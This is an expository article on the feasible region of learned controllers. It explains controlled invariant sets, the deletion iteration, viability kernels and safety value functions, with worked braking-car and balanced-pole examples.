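# The feasible region of a learned controller: controlled invariant sets, safety value functions, and constraints that cannot all be met

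## What does it mean for a controller to keep a constraint at every step?

A controller is a device or program that reads the state of a system at regular intervals and chooses what to do next each time. Examples include cruise control in a car and the software that keeps a walking robot upright. Most controllers must respect limits, called constraints, while doing their job. For example, a reactor vessel must not overheat, and a robot arm must not hit the person beside it. Some constraints can be broken occasionally, but others must hold at every step. For those, the controller has to look ahead, because by the time the system is close to the limit, it may be too late to avoid crossing it. The *feasible region* is the set of states from which a controller can still keep the system within the limit forever. Control theorists studied this region in the early 1970s, and machine learning researchers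 took it up much later, once programs began to learn their own control rules by trial and error.

### A car and an obstacle

Emergency braking is a common example in this field, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses a version simple enough to work by hand. A car drives towards a stationary obstacle. Its *state*, s, is its distance to the obstacle and its speed. The *action*, a, is how hard the car brakes, and full braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. Suppose the controller acts once a second. A car moving at 10 metres per second that brakes fully slows to 5 metres per second in the first second, covering 7.5 metres, and stops at the end of the next second after another 2.5 metres.

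Speed has to be part of the state, because two cars 12 metres from the same wall have very different futures if one is crawling and the other is moving fast. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, or sometimes a probability for each action.

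The constraint is a function of the state as well:

h(s) = −distance ≤ 0

When the car is 12 metres from the obstacle, h is −12, and at contact it is 0. If the car's calculated position is 3 metres past the face of the obstacle, h is 3, the distance by which the braking fell short. So the car meets the constraint when h(s) ≤ 0, and a larger positive value is a worse violation.

Some papers use the opposite sign convention. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define failure as a margin g(s) below zero, and a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method that counts values of zero or more as safe. For the car, such a function would be the distance itself. To translate between conventions, one reverses the sign and swaps "largest" and "smallest" throughout. The sign convention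 is the first thing to check in a paper in this area, since a value of +5 is a crash under one convention and a comfortable margin under the other.

### Reward, return and the Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning a program improves its policy through experience, guided by a number called the *reward* that it receives after each action. Suppose the car earns, each second, a reward equal to its speed at the start of that second, so that progress pays. The program tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

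r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the rewards never stop. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a car starts 12 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second. If it brakes fully at once, it stops 2 metres short of the obstacle, and its discounted rewards are 10, then 0.9 × 5, then 0, for a return of 14.5.

The *value function* V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards. It obeys a consistency condition, the *Bellman equation*, which for the car (where chance plays no part) reads

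V(s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here a is the action the policy picks in s, and s′ is the state that follows. In the example, the value at 12 metres is 10 plus 0.9 times 5, the value one second later. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this equation because it lets a program correct its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, without waiting for the final outcome. The value is a sum, so a good step can make up for a bad one. The *safety value function*, which describes the feasible region, obeys a similar equation but records the worst value of h along the future path, so later steps cannot make up for a bad one.

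Reward alone will not keep the car from hitting the obstacle. If the car coasts for one second and only then brakes, it earns 10 and then 0.9 × 10 before it crashes and the run ends. This return of 19 is higher than the careful policy's. We could subtract a penalty for crashing, much as Sutton and Barto do in their example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot receives +1 for each can and −3 if its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it. But other rewards can outweigh a penalty. If searching on a low battery brings in enough cans, the best policy accepts an occasional rescue. That is acceptable for a can-collecting robot. Where no penalty seems right, researchers take the constraint out of the reward and state it separately, in one of two quite different ways.

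### Two meanings of "safe"

The traditional way is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is the arrangement of states, actions, dynamics and rewards described above.) Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected discounted sum of costs within a budget b:

E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …] ≤ b

E is the average over everything that varies between runs, including where they start. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple cost, which in the paper's notation is 1 when h(s) > 0 and 0 otherwise.

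A *statewise constraint* makes a blunter demand:

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

The constraint must hold at every step, not just on average or within a total budget for violations. Zhao and colleagues argue that many important real-world constraints are of this type. For example, whether a car has collided depends on where it is now, regardless of its record so far. In their other example, a robot holding a glass may release it only over a stable surface, and a single violation makes the task fail permanently.

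A policy can keep its average cost within budget and still crash every time the car starts from a particular position. Suppose the car makes 100 runs, always starting at 10 metres per second. It starts 41 metres from the obstacle in 98 of them and 12 metres away in the other two. The policy is to coast while the obstacle is more than 11 metres away and otherwise to brake fully. From 41 metres, the car coasts for three seconds, begins to brake at 11 metres and stops with 1 metre to spare. From 12 metres, it coasts for one second, which leaves it 2 metres from the obstacle and still travelling at 10 metres per second, so it crashes. If each crash costs 1 and ends the run, the average cost is 0.02 even before discounting, well within a budget of 0.05.

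More training would not necessarily help. Moving the braking point out to 12 metres lets the car stop safely from both starting positions. The runs from 41 metres don't change, but the return from 12 metres drops from 19 to 14.5. Of these two policies, a learner that maximises return within the budget will pick the one that crashes, because it has the higher return and the budget leaves room for the crash.

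Discounting also gives late crashes little weight. With γ = 0.9, a crash fifty steps ahead adds 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to the sum, so a policy that crashed on every run, but late, would pass too.

Ma and colleagues object that a constraint on an average can hold while particular states are unsafe, and that the user cannot tell which states those are. Yu and colleagues object to averaging over time, because a car must keep its distance at every moment and a single lapse can cause a collision. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out that an agent can violate the constraint at particular steps while its total cost stays under the threshold. Oh and colleagues object that a CMDP still allows a rare catastrophe in a single run.

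These criticisms are fair when the constraint is about collisions, but they have less force for quantities that add up, such as fuel or wear. A budget is also practical because it is a single inequality. The statewise constraint requires a separate inequality for every starting state and time step, which means infinitely many when states are continuous. However, Yu and colleagues show that the statewise form can also express a budget on a single run, by making the remaining budget part of the state and requiring that it never fall below zero.

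Some formulations lie in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the discounted cost must stay under a threshold with probability 1. This limits the cost of each run rather than the average over runs, but a run can still violate the constraint if its total discounted cost stays under the threshold. With a threshold of 1, even the crash from 12 metres would be allowed. Another version requires the system to stay inside the constraint set, the set of states with h(s) ≤ 0, over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitably chosen limit on expected cost can imply this condition, though the two are not equivalent. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of any violation is at most the expected number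 of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected cost at or below δ guarantees the condition. However, a policy can meet the condition without meeting that cost limit. One that violates the constraint in 2 per cent of runs, for ten steps each time, satisfies the condition with δ = 0.05 but has an expected cost of 0.2.

### The question that a budget hides

Setting the budget to zero makes the two meanings of "safe" the same if each violation adds 1 to the sum and nothing else adds to it. The expected sum can then be zero only if violations have zero probability. Oh and colleagues describe their own never-fail formulation as a limiting case of the CMDP in this sense.

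Now suppose the car can also start 8 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second. It has not yet hit anything, and h is −8, but full braking needs 10 metres, so it will overshoot by 2 metres even under the best policy. If one run in a hundred starts there, no policy can meet a budget of zero, and the problem has no solution. A budget of 0.05 leaves room for this unavoidable crash, which adds 0.01 to the average. An avoidable crash from an equally common start would add the same amount, so the average doesn't show which crashes the policy could have prevented.

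Requiring the constraint to hold at every step therefore raises a question that a positive budget lets us skip, which is whether any policy can meet the constraint from a given starting state. Ma and colleagues observe that a CMDP classifies policies as feasible or infeasible but does not classify states. They instead impose the constraint separately on each starting state from which some policy can satisfy it. They still limit a discounted cost for each state, so their constraint falls between the usual CMDP constraint and requiring h(s) ≤ 0 at every step. The car is one of the few systems whose states can be classified with one line of algebra. It is safe if it has at least as much room as its braking distance, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its maximum deceleration.

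### From target tubes to learned controllers

Control theorists studied this question first. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked when a controller can keep a system's whole trajectory inside a "tube", a prescribed set of states for each time step up to some final one. The designer knows only that the disturbances to the system lie within certain bounds. The usual approach at the time was to minimise an average deviation. Bertsekas and Rhodes wanted a guarantee, so they treated the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst allowed disturbance after each move by the controller. They had in mind chemical processes that must stay clear of a critical region, and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

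A year later, in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) removed the final time step and asked when feedback can keep a state in a given region forever. He used "region of feasibility" for the set of starting states from which some control law satisfies all the constraints. He also remarked that requiring the constraints to hold at all times is equivalent to assigning a cost of zero if they do and infinity if one ever fails, so the requirement, unlike a budget, allows no violations.

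Much of the later theory was developed for *model predictive control*, in which the controller solves a new short planning problem at every step and carries out the first action of the plan. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains why those results do not carry over directly to learned controllers. Those results cover policies that solve a particular planning problem and so satisfy its constraints by construction. A reinforcement learning policy is only a mapping from states to actions, and partway through training it may not solve any constrained problem. We therefore have to determine from the policy itself which states it is safe in.

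Learning also makes "at every step" ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for a safe policy once training has converged from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. The second kind requires either substantial prior knowledge of the system or very cautious exploration that starts from an already safe policy.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom to keep every part of its body out of a protected region around a person. The learning program has no equations for the robot's dynamics, and there is no braking-distance formula. Because the motors are limited, a robot that is clear of the person now may have no way to stay clear, and a hard enough push can put it in such a state whatever its policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes the same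 problem for any learner without a model, where neither the dynamics nor the long-run boundary of safety is known before learning starts.

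## Which states can be kept safe forever, and why do the rest end in a violation?

Most systems have no formula like the one for braking distance, but control theory defines the feasible region for all of them and provides a procedure that finds it by elimination. The braking car is simple enough that we can check both the definition and the procedure by hand.

### Fifteen metres away at 20 metres per second

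Yang and colleagues illustrate their feasibility theory with a car that has stronger brakes than the one above and acts more often. It chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can slow by up to 10 metres per second every second, so each step takes at most 1 metre per second off its speed. In their simulation the car covers each step at the speed it had when the step began:

d′ = d − 0.1v

v′ = v − b, with b between 0 and 1

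Here d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, b is the speed the brakes remove, and the dashes mark the values one step later. The constraint function is h = −d, as before.

A car that brakes fully from 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in the first step, 1.9 in the second, and so on down to 0.1 in the twentieth. For any whole-number speed v, the stopping distance is

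0.1 × (v + (v − 1) + … + 1) = 0.05·v(v + 1)

which comes to 21 metres when v is 20.

Suppose the car is 15 metres away at that speed. It meets the constraint comfortably, since h is −15. After nine steps of full braking it has covered 14.4 metres, so it is 0.6 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 11 metres per second. On the tenth step it travels another 1.1 metres, which raises h to 0.5, and it hits the obstacle. Braking less hard at any point would have left the car moving faster and brought it closer to the obstacle, so the collision was already unavoidable one second before it happened.

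The familiar formula for stopping distance, v²/20 for these brakes, gives 20 metres at 20 metres per second, while the exact sum gives 21. Yang and colleagues use the formula to describe the edge of the feasible region. It assumes that speed falls smoothly, but the simulated car holds its speed for a tenth of a second at a time. The missing metre hardly matters in a plot, but it does matter for a guarantee. A car at 20 metres and 20 metres per second is exactly on the formula's boundary. One step of full braking brings it to 18 metres and 19 metres per second, where by the formula it needs 18.05 metres to stop, so it has left the supposedly safe set. By the exact sum, a car that starts at 21 metres moves to 19 metres and 19 metres per second, where it needs 19 metres to stop, so it stays in the safe set.

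The most obvious reason for the collision is that the brakes have a limit. If they could remove any amount of speed at once, the car would need only 2 metres to stop, and with brakes half as strong it would need 41. Momentum also contributes. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only a step later, so nothing the controller does now affects where the car will be in a tenth of a second. A two-step delay in the brakes' response adds another 4 metres, so the car needs 25. Disturbances, such as ice that halves the grip, also increase the distance needed. A controller that must always be ready for ice needs the 41 metres even when the road turns out to be dry.

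### Sets that the controller never has to leave

A set Ω of states inside the constraint set is *controlled invariant* if the controller can always stay in it for one more step:

for every state s in Ω, there is an action a such that f(s, a) is in Ω

where f(s, a) is the next state. (If chance plays a part, Oh and colleagues require every next state that could occur to lie in Ω.) The definition mentions only a single step, which makes it much easier to check than a condition on the whole future. But it does guarantee the whole future. A controller that starts in Ω takes an action that keeps the state in Ω, and then it can do the same again. Every state in Ω meets the constraint, so the controller never violates it.

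The stationary cars that have not passed the obstacle form a controlled invariant set, because a stationary car can stay where it is. All the cars with at least their stopping distance left also form one, because full braking keeps that true from one step to the next. The constraint set is not controlled invariant, because it includes the car at 15 metres.

A set can also fail the test when every state in it is safe. An example is the set of all states at least 30 metres from the obstacle with a speed of at most 20 metres per second. Each of these cars has more room than it needs, but one at exactly 30 metres and 20 metres per second will be at 28 metres after the next step, outside the set, whatever it does. A set of safe states passes only if, from each state, the car can do something that keeps it in the set at the next step.

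### Why there is a largest one

The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Any state in the union belongs to one of the two sets, and from there some action leads to a state in the same set, and therefore in the union. The same argument works for any number of sets, even infinitely many, so the union of all controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant. This is the largest such set, usually written Ω*. It may be empty, in which case no state can be kept safe forever.

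No controller can stay safe from a state s₀ outside Ω*. If one could, the states it passed through, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, would all meet the constraint, and each would have an action leading to the next. These states would form a controlled invariant set, so Ω*, which contains every such set, would contain s₀. This contradicts the assumption that s₀ is outside Ω*. The argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so giving the controller memory or a clock would not help.

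Oh and colleagues prove a version for systems that involve chance, in which no policy starting outside Ω* avoids failure with probability 1. This is weaker than saying failure is certain, because an individual run may still avoid it. To prove the result, they take a policy and collect all the states from which it avoids failure with probability 1. Every state that could follow one of these must also be in the set, since otherwise there would be some chance of a later failure, so the set is controlled invariant. If it contained a state outside Ω*, adding it to Ω* would produce a larger controlled invariant set, which is impossible because Ω* is the largest.

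Their lemma covers only policies whose action depends on the current state alone. But Bertsekas had already shown in *Infinite Time Reachability* that, when disturbances are bounded and the guarantee must hold for all of them, if a control law that changes over time can keep the system in a region, then so can one that stays the same.

Ω* is therefore exactly the feasible region. Yang and colleagues reach the same result differently. They consider every constraint that a designer might give the planner in place of the real one, and combine the states from which the planner would then always have a solution. They prove that a state is in this combined region exactly when some policy can meet the real constraint at every future step.

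A single policy can keep the system safe from every state in Ω*, because it needs only one action in each state that leads back into Ω*. Often there are several such actions. At 20 metres per second, a car with 23 metres of room can coast for another step. With 22 metres it must brake at half strength or more, and with 21 metres it must brake fully. Bertsekas pointed out that this gives the designer a collection of control laws, and that it may be possible to choose one with other useful properties, such as stability.

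### Finding the region by deletion

The proof that Ω* exists does not provide a practical way to find it, since nobody can list every controlled invariant set. The method that Bertsekas studied works in the other direction. Start with the constraint set and delete every state from which no action leads back into the set. This may strand other states whose only safe moves led to the deleted ones, so repeat the process on the smaller set, and continue until a pass deletes nothing:

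S₀ = the constraint set

Sₖ₊₁ = the states in Sₖ from which some action leads into Sₖ

After k passes, the remaining states are those from which the controller can meet the constraint for at least k more steps. With disturbances, an action counts only if it keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance the designer allows.

If a pass deletes nothing, the remaining set is Ω*. Every state in this set has an action that leads back into it, so the set is controlled invariant. Every state in Ω* has an action that leads to a state in Ω*, so no pass deletes any of them, and the remaining set also contains all of Ω*.

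To run the method on the braking car, we measure distance in tenths of a metre and allow only whole-number speeds. At each step the distance falls by the speed, d′ = d − v, and the speed either falls by 1 or stays the same. The table gives the smallest distance that remains after each pass.

| Passes completed | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
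| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At speed 3 the car moves 3 units in the next step, so the first pass deletes every distance below 3. The car can then slow to speed 2, which needs 2 units after the first pass, so the second pass raises the requirement at speed 3 to 3 + 2 = 5. Speed 2 needs 3 units after the second pass, so the third pass raises the requirement at speed 3 to 3 + 3 = 6. The fourth pass changes nothing.

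The final distances of 0, 1, 3 and 6 equal v(v + 1)/2, the stopping distance given earlier, in tenths of a metre. The method produces them even though its rule includes nothing about stopping or braking as hard as possible.

If a state is deleted in pass k, a violation can be put off until step k at the latest. For example, the state with speed 3 and 5 units of room is deleted in the third pass. If the car brakes as hard as it can, its distance goes from 5 to 2, then to 0, then to −1, which violates the constraint on the third step. The state at 15 metres and 20 metres per second is deleted in the tenth pass, so the car can put off a violation until the tenth step.

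### Viability theory and set invariance

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the same region in 1985 as the *viability kernel* of a set, which consists of the starting states from which at least one path stays in the set forever. His viability theory mostly works in continuous time and describes a system by a *differential inclusion*, which gives each state a set of possible rates of change instead of just one. The car's state has one for each braking force. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* gives an algorithm for computing the kernel. For a car that brakes continuously, the kernel is the set of states with d ≥ v²/20, so the textbook formula is exact in that case.

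This definition requires at least one path to stay in the set, whereas the *invariance kernel*, which Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012) study in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*, requires every possible path to stay in it, whatever the input. The car's invariance kernel contains only states in which the car is stationary, because a moving car that coasts will eventually reach the obstacle. The invariance kernel is the right set to use when nobody controls the input or the controller is unreliable.

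Maggiore and his coauthors show that, for two-dimensional systems with one input, the boundary of the invariance kernel is made up of paths that the system follows under two extreme versions of its dynamics. Similarly, a car that starts on the boundary of its feasible region and brakes fully moves along that boundary until it stops.

By the end of the 1990s, control theory had a large literature on invariant sets, which a system never leaves once inside. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys this work and its uses in constrained control, robustness analysis and controller design. Oh and colleagues cite the survey for the notion of invariance they use to define a reinforcement learner's safe policies.

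### When the deletions stop

With a finite number of states the method must stop, because every pass that changes anything deletes at least one state. Bertsekas noted that this covers any solution on a digital computer. But a computer has to replace a continuous system with a grid of sample states, and the answer is exact only for that grid. The grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values each for distance and speed, the car has 10,000 states. A humanoid with 29 joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, and even ten values for each of these 58 variables would give 10⁵⁸ states. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend constructing invariant sets mainly for low-dimensional systems with known dynamics.

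With continuous states, the method may go on forever. Consider a balanced pole whose lean x doubles at each step unless the controller corrects it, and suppose that the controller can correct it by at most 1:

x′ = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

The lean must stay between −2 and 2. From a lean of 1, a full correction brings the pole back to exactly 1, but any larger lean keeps growing. The feasible region therefore runs from −1 to 1. The deletion method starts with a limit of 2 and lowers it to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. After k passes the limit is 1 + 1/2ᵏ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

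*Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) notes that the standard method may never finish and that the sets it produces before then are not controlled invariant. In the pole example, the best the controller can do from a lean of 1.125 is 1.25, which is outside the third set. Stopping early therefore gives an *outer approximation*, which contains every feasible state but also some from which a violation is unavoidable. From a lean of 1.1, the best possible path is 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6, which violates the constraint on the fourth step. A controller that treated the third set as safe would have accepted that starting state.

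Recent algorithms still have this limitation. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) applies a similar iteration to systems with no control input. Its algorithm returns the exact set if the iteration settles or the set becomes empty, but only an outer approximation if it first reaches a preset maximum number of passes. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) covers controllers that choose among several modes of operation. It fixes a precision in advance to guarantee that its algorithm stops, but the result is again an outer approximation.

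Building the region from the inside makes it safer to stop early. The designer starts with the upright pole, x = 0, and repeatedly adds the states from which the controller can reach the current set in one step. The limit on x grows from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and after ten passes it is within a thousandth of 1. Each of these sets is controlled invariant, so the designer can stop after any pass and still have a guarantee, though the set leaves out some feasible states. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), a survey of methods that use flat-sided sets, describes the feasible region as the limit of such a growing sequence when the constraint set is closed and bounded.

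Growing a set in this way finds only states from which the controller can reach the starting set. This is enough for the car and the pole, but it can miss states from which an aircraft can stay safe by circling without ever coming to rest. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) shows that, for linear systems without disturbances, the states that the controller can bring to the origin in finite time without violating a constraint fill the whole feasible region except possibly its boundary. For example, a pole with a lean of exactly 1 is on the boundary, and the controller can hold that lean but never reduce it.

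The same paper also constructs an invariant set that contains the whole feasible region but may extend beyond the constraint set by a small margin δ. The resulting guarantee is permanent, but it only covers a slightly looser constraint. This may be fine if the original limit included a safety margin, but not if the limit is the surface of a wall.

Another option is to look only for sets with a simple shape. Bertsekas showed how to compute ellipsoidal invariant sets with a matrix recursion for linear systems whose disturbances and control inputs lie in ellipsoids, along with a linear control law that keeps the system inside the set. This works if some linear control law can stabilise the system and the control limits are loose enough. The method takes little computation, but an ellipsoid may leave out much of the feasible region.

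The deletion method can also fail more seriously, because even its limit can be the wrong set. Bertsekas gives a mathematical counterexample, and a drone with an unlimited fuel tank shows the same effect. On the launch pad, the controller loads any whole number of litres and must then take off. The drone burns one litre per step and must never run dry. For any number of steps, some load lasts long enough, so no pass deletes the launch pad. But every load eventually runs out, so the feasible region is empty.

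Bertsekas proves that this cannot happen if the dynamics are continuous and both the constraint set and the set of allowed actions are closed and bounded. The pole meets these conditions, so its limits converge to the correct ones. The drone fails them because its possible loads have no upper limit. If its tank held at most ten litres, the eleventh pass would remove the launch pad from the set.

### A doomed state or a bad policy

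A car may crash because no policy could have kept it safe from its starting state, or because its own policy failed where another would have succeeded. Suppose a car starts 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its policy is to coast while the obstacle is more than 18 metres away and otherwise to brake fully. The car needs 21 metres to stop from that speed, so the starting state is feasible, with 9 metres to spare. But the policy doesn't brake until only 18 metres remain, and the car crashes 1.9 seconds after the start.

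The mistake that made the crash unavoidable came well before the car's last few actions. At 0.4 seconds the car was 22 metres away and could still have stopped. It coasted for one more step, which brought it to 20 metres at the same speed, and from then on no policy could have prevented the crash. The car crashed 1.4 seconds later, although it braked as hard as it could for most of that time.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy feasible in a state if that policy meets the constraint at every future step from there. The state itself is feasible if some policy does. A policy's feasible region is therefore always part of the full feasible region, and it can be much smaller. For example, at 20 metres per second, the policy that waits until 18 metres to brake crashes from every starting distance, although every distance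 of 21 metres or more is feasible at that speed.

Training can help only in the second case. It can make the policy brake earlier, which enlarges the policy's feasible region, but it cannot prevent a violation when the car starts at 15 metres. Yang and colleagues therefore look for policies that keep every feasible state safe, and choose the one with the highest return. They also expect a larger feasible region to improve performance, because it gives the policy more states in which to look for reward.

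For a system without a braking formula, it can be hard to tell whether a different policy would have avoided a violation. A single policy that stays safe forever proves that its starting state is feasible, but no number of failed policies proves that a state is infeasible, because an untried one might succeed. Proving infeasibility requires ruling out every policy. The deletion method does this for each state it removes, even if it stops before removing all the infeasible states.

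## How does a safety value function describe the feasible region?

The deletion method classifies each state only as feasible or infeasible, so a car with 1 metre to spare gets the same result as a car with 100. A *safety value function* gives each state a number, the largest value of h that the system will reach from that state onward. A state is feasible exactly when this number is 0 or less under the best policy.

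### The worst value still to come

Suppose a policy π takes the system from state s through the states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on. The safety value of π in s is the largest h along the way:

Vₕ(s, π) = max{h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …}

The *optimal* safety value is the smallest that any policy can achieve:

Vₕ(s) = min over all policies π of Vₕ(s, π)

The subscript distinguishes both from V, the ordinary value function, which adds up rewards.

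The car starts 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and coasts until 18 metres remain. It overshoots by 3 metres, so the policy's safety value is 3. Full braking from the start would leave 9 metres to spare, and no policy does better, so the optimal value is −9. The 12-metre difference is the distance the car coasts before braking.

Vₕ(s, π) is the largest constraint value that π produces starting from s, so it is at most 0 exactly when π meets the constraint at every step. If s is feasible, some policy does this, and Vₕ(s) ≤ 0 because Vₕ(s) is the minimum over all policies. Conversely, if Vₕ(s) ≤ 0, the policy that achieves the minimum never violates the constraint, so s is feasible.

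The converse assumes that some policy achieves the minimum. If every policy violated the constraint, but some did so by ever smaller amounts, the values could approach 0 even though no policy was safe. This cannot happen if the dynamics and h are continuous and the set of allowed actions is closed and bounded. Similar conditions ruled out the drone with the unlimited fuel tank.

### A maximum in place of a sum

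Nobody can check infinitely many steps one at a time, but the list has a structure that makes this unnecessary. For a fixed policy, we can separate the first entry from the rest:

max{h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …} = max{h(s₀), max{h(s₁), h(s₂), …}}

The inner maximum is the same policy's safety value one step later. Writing s′ for the next state, we get

Vₕ(s, π) = max{h(s), Vₕ(s′, π)}

Yu and colleagues call this the self-consistency condition, and it holds for every policy, good or bad. For the optimal value, the controller also gets to choose the action. It can no longer change h(s), so its choice affects only the second term, and the best choice leads to the next state with the lowest optimal value:

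Vₕ(s) = max{h(s), min over a of Vₕ(s′)}

This is the *safety Bellman equation*. For the braking car at whole-number speeds, the solution is the stopping distance minus the distance available:

Vₕ = 0.05·v(v + 1) − d

At 25 metres and 20 metres per second, this gives 21 − 25 = −4. The equation gives the same result. Full braking takes the car to 23 metres and 19 metres per second, where the value is 19 − 23 = −4. Coasting takes it to 23 metres at 20 metres per second, where the value is 21 − 23 = −2. The smaller of these is −4, which is larger than the current h of −25, so the value is −4. At 15 metres and 20 metres per second, the value is 6, although h is still −15.

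The ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), has a sum where the safety version has a maximum, so the safety value depends only on the worst moment. As long as that moment still lies ahead, no action can lower the optimal value, and the best action keeps it constant. A car that brakes fully from 25 metres keeps its value of −4 until it stops 4 metres from the obstacle. If it coasts instead, the value rises to −2, then 0, then 2, because each step of coasting uses up 2 metres of margin that later braking cannot recover.

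The maximum also allows the equation to have more than one solution. A stationary car 4 metres from the obstacle stays there, so the equation reduces to Vₕ(s) = max{−4, Vₕ(s)}, which every number from −4 upwards satisfies. The true safety value is the smallest solution. The ordinary equation does not have this problem when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, and reinforcement learning methods usually add a discount to the safety equation to make its solution unique.

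Without a discount, the starting estimate can affect the result. We can start with h and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, the estimate is the smallest peak that the controller can achieve over the next k steps. For the car at 15 metres and 20 metres per second, the estimate rises from −15 to −13 after one round and −11.1 after two. It reaches −0.6 after nine rounds, 0.5 after ten and 6 after twenty, then stays at 6.

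The estimate becomes positive in the tenth round, and the deletion method removes this state in its tenth pass. In general, a state's estimate is at most 0 after k rounds exactly when the state remains after k passes. The deletion method is the same computation, but it keeps only the sign of each estimate.

### What the size of the value means

The value has the same units as h. For the car, −4 means that the best policy leaves 4 metres to spare at the closest point, and 6 means that the car overshoots by 6 metres however well it brakes. The value is never smaller than the current h, because the present is one of the moments it covers.

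The gap between the value and h measures how much the dynamics reduce the safety margin. At 20 metres per second it is 21 metres, wherever the obstacle is. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks to predict this gap for mobile robots. The robot computes its distance to known obstacles directly and subtracts the predicted gap, which the network's design prevents from being negative. Even a wrong prediction therefore cannot mark a position inside a known obstacle as safe. If the network underestimates the gap, however, a state from which the robot cannot stop in time can still be classified as safe.

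The controller can use the slope of the value function to choose between ways of becoming safer. For the car at 20 metres per second, an extra metre of room lowers the value by 1, while slowing by 1 metre per second lowers it by 2. Derajić uses the slope to find the best direction for evading an obstacle.

But the size of the value can be misleading, because a state with a value well below zero may still be on the edge of the feasible region. For the balanced pole, let h = |x| − 2. At a lean of exactly 1, the edge of the feasible region, the controller can hold the pole still, so the safety value is −1. From a lean of 1.001, the pole tips further whatever the controller does, and in this model the lean grows without limit, so the safety value is infinite. The value of −1 correctly measures how close the pole will come to its limit, but it doesn't reflect that the slightest push outward would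 make failure unavoidable.

The safety value also depends on how the designer writes the constraint. Doubling h doubles every safety value but leaves the feasible region unchanged. If h is 1 when a collision has occurred and 0 otherwise, the safety value is also 0 or 1 and gives no margin.

### Which actions are safe

To choose an action, a controller can use the *safety Q-function*, which assigns a value to each combination of state and action:

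Qₕ(s, a) = max{h(s), Vₕ(s′)}

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. Qₕ(s, a) is the worst value of h if the controller takes a now and afterwards acts as safely as possible. Its minimum over all actions is Vₕ(s). An action is safe if Qₕ(s, a) ≤ 0, and a state is feasible if it has at least one safe action. A controller with Qₕ can compare actions directly, whereas one with only Vₕ needs a model of the dynamics to predict where each action leads.

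The table gives Qₕ for the car at 20 metres per second.

| Distance (metres) | Coast | Brake at half strength | Brake fully | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −2 | −3 | −4 | all |
| 23 | 0 | −1 | −2 | all |
| 22 | 1 | 0 | −1 | half strength or more |
| 21 | 2 | 1 | 0 | full braking only |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 6 | none |

A controller that always minimised Qₕ would brake fully in every row, even with 100 metres to spare, which would be safe but useless for getting anywhere. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only on the boundary of the feasible region. In the interior, the controller can pursue other goals, such as moving a robot arm quickly to pick up an object.

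This is exact when the controller can react continuously, but the braking car acts only every tenth of a second. At 22 metres it is inside the feasible region with 1 metre to spare, but it must not coast, because one step of coasting would use up 2 metres. At this speed, the controller's choices are restricted whenever the car has less than 2 metres to spare. If it acted a hundred times a second, the restricted zone would be only 0.2 metres wide.

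Intervening only at the boundary is also risky. Derajić considers it impractical because it lets the system approach the boundary at full speed. Control barrier functions limit the speed of approach.

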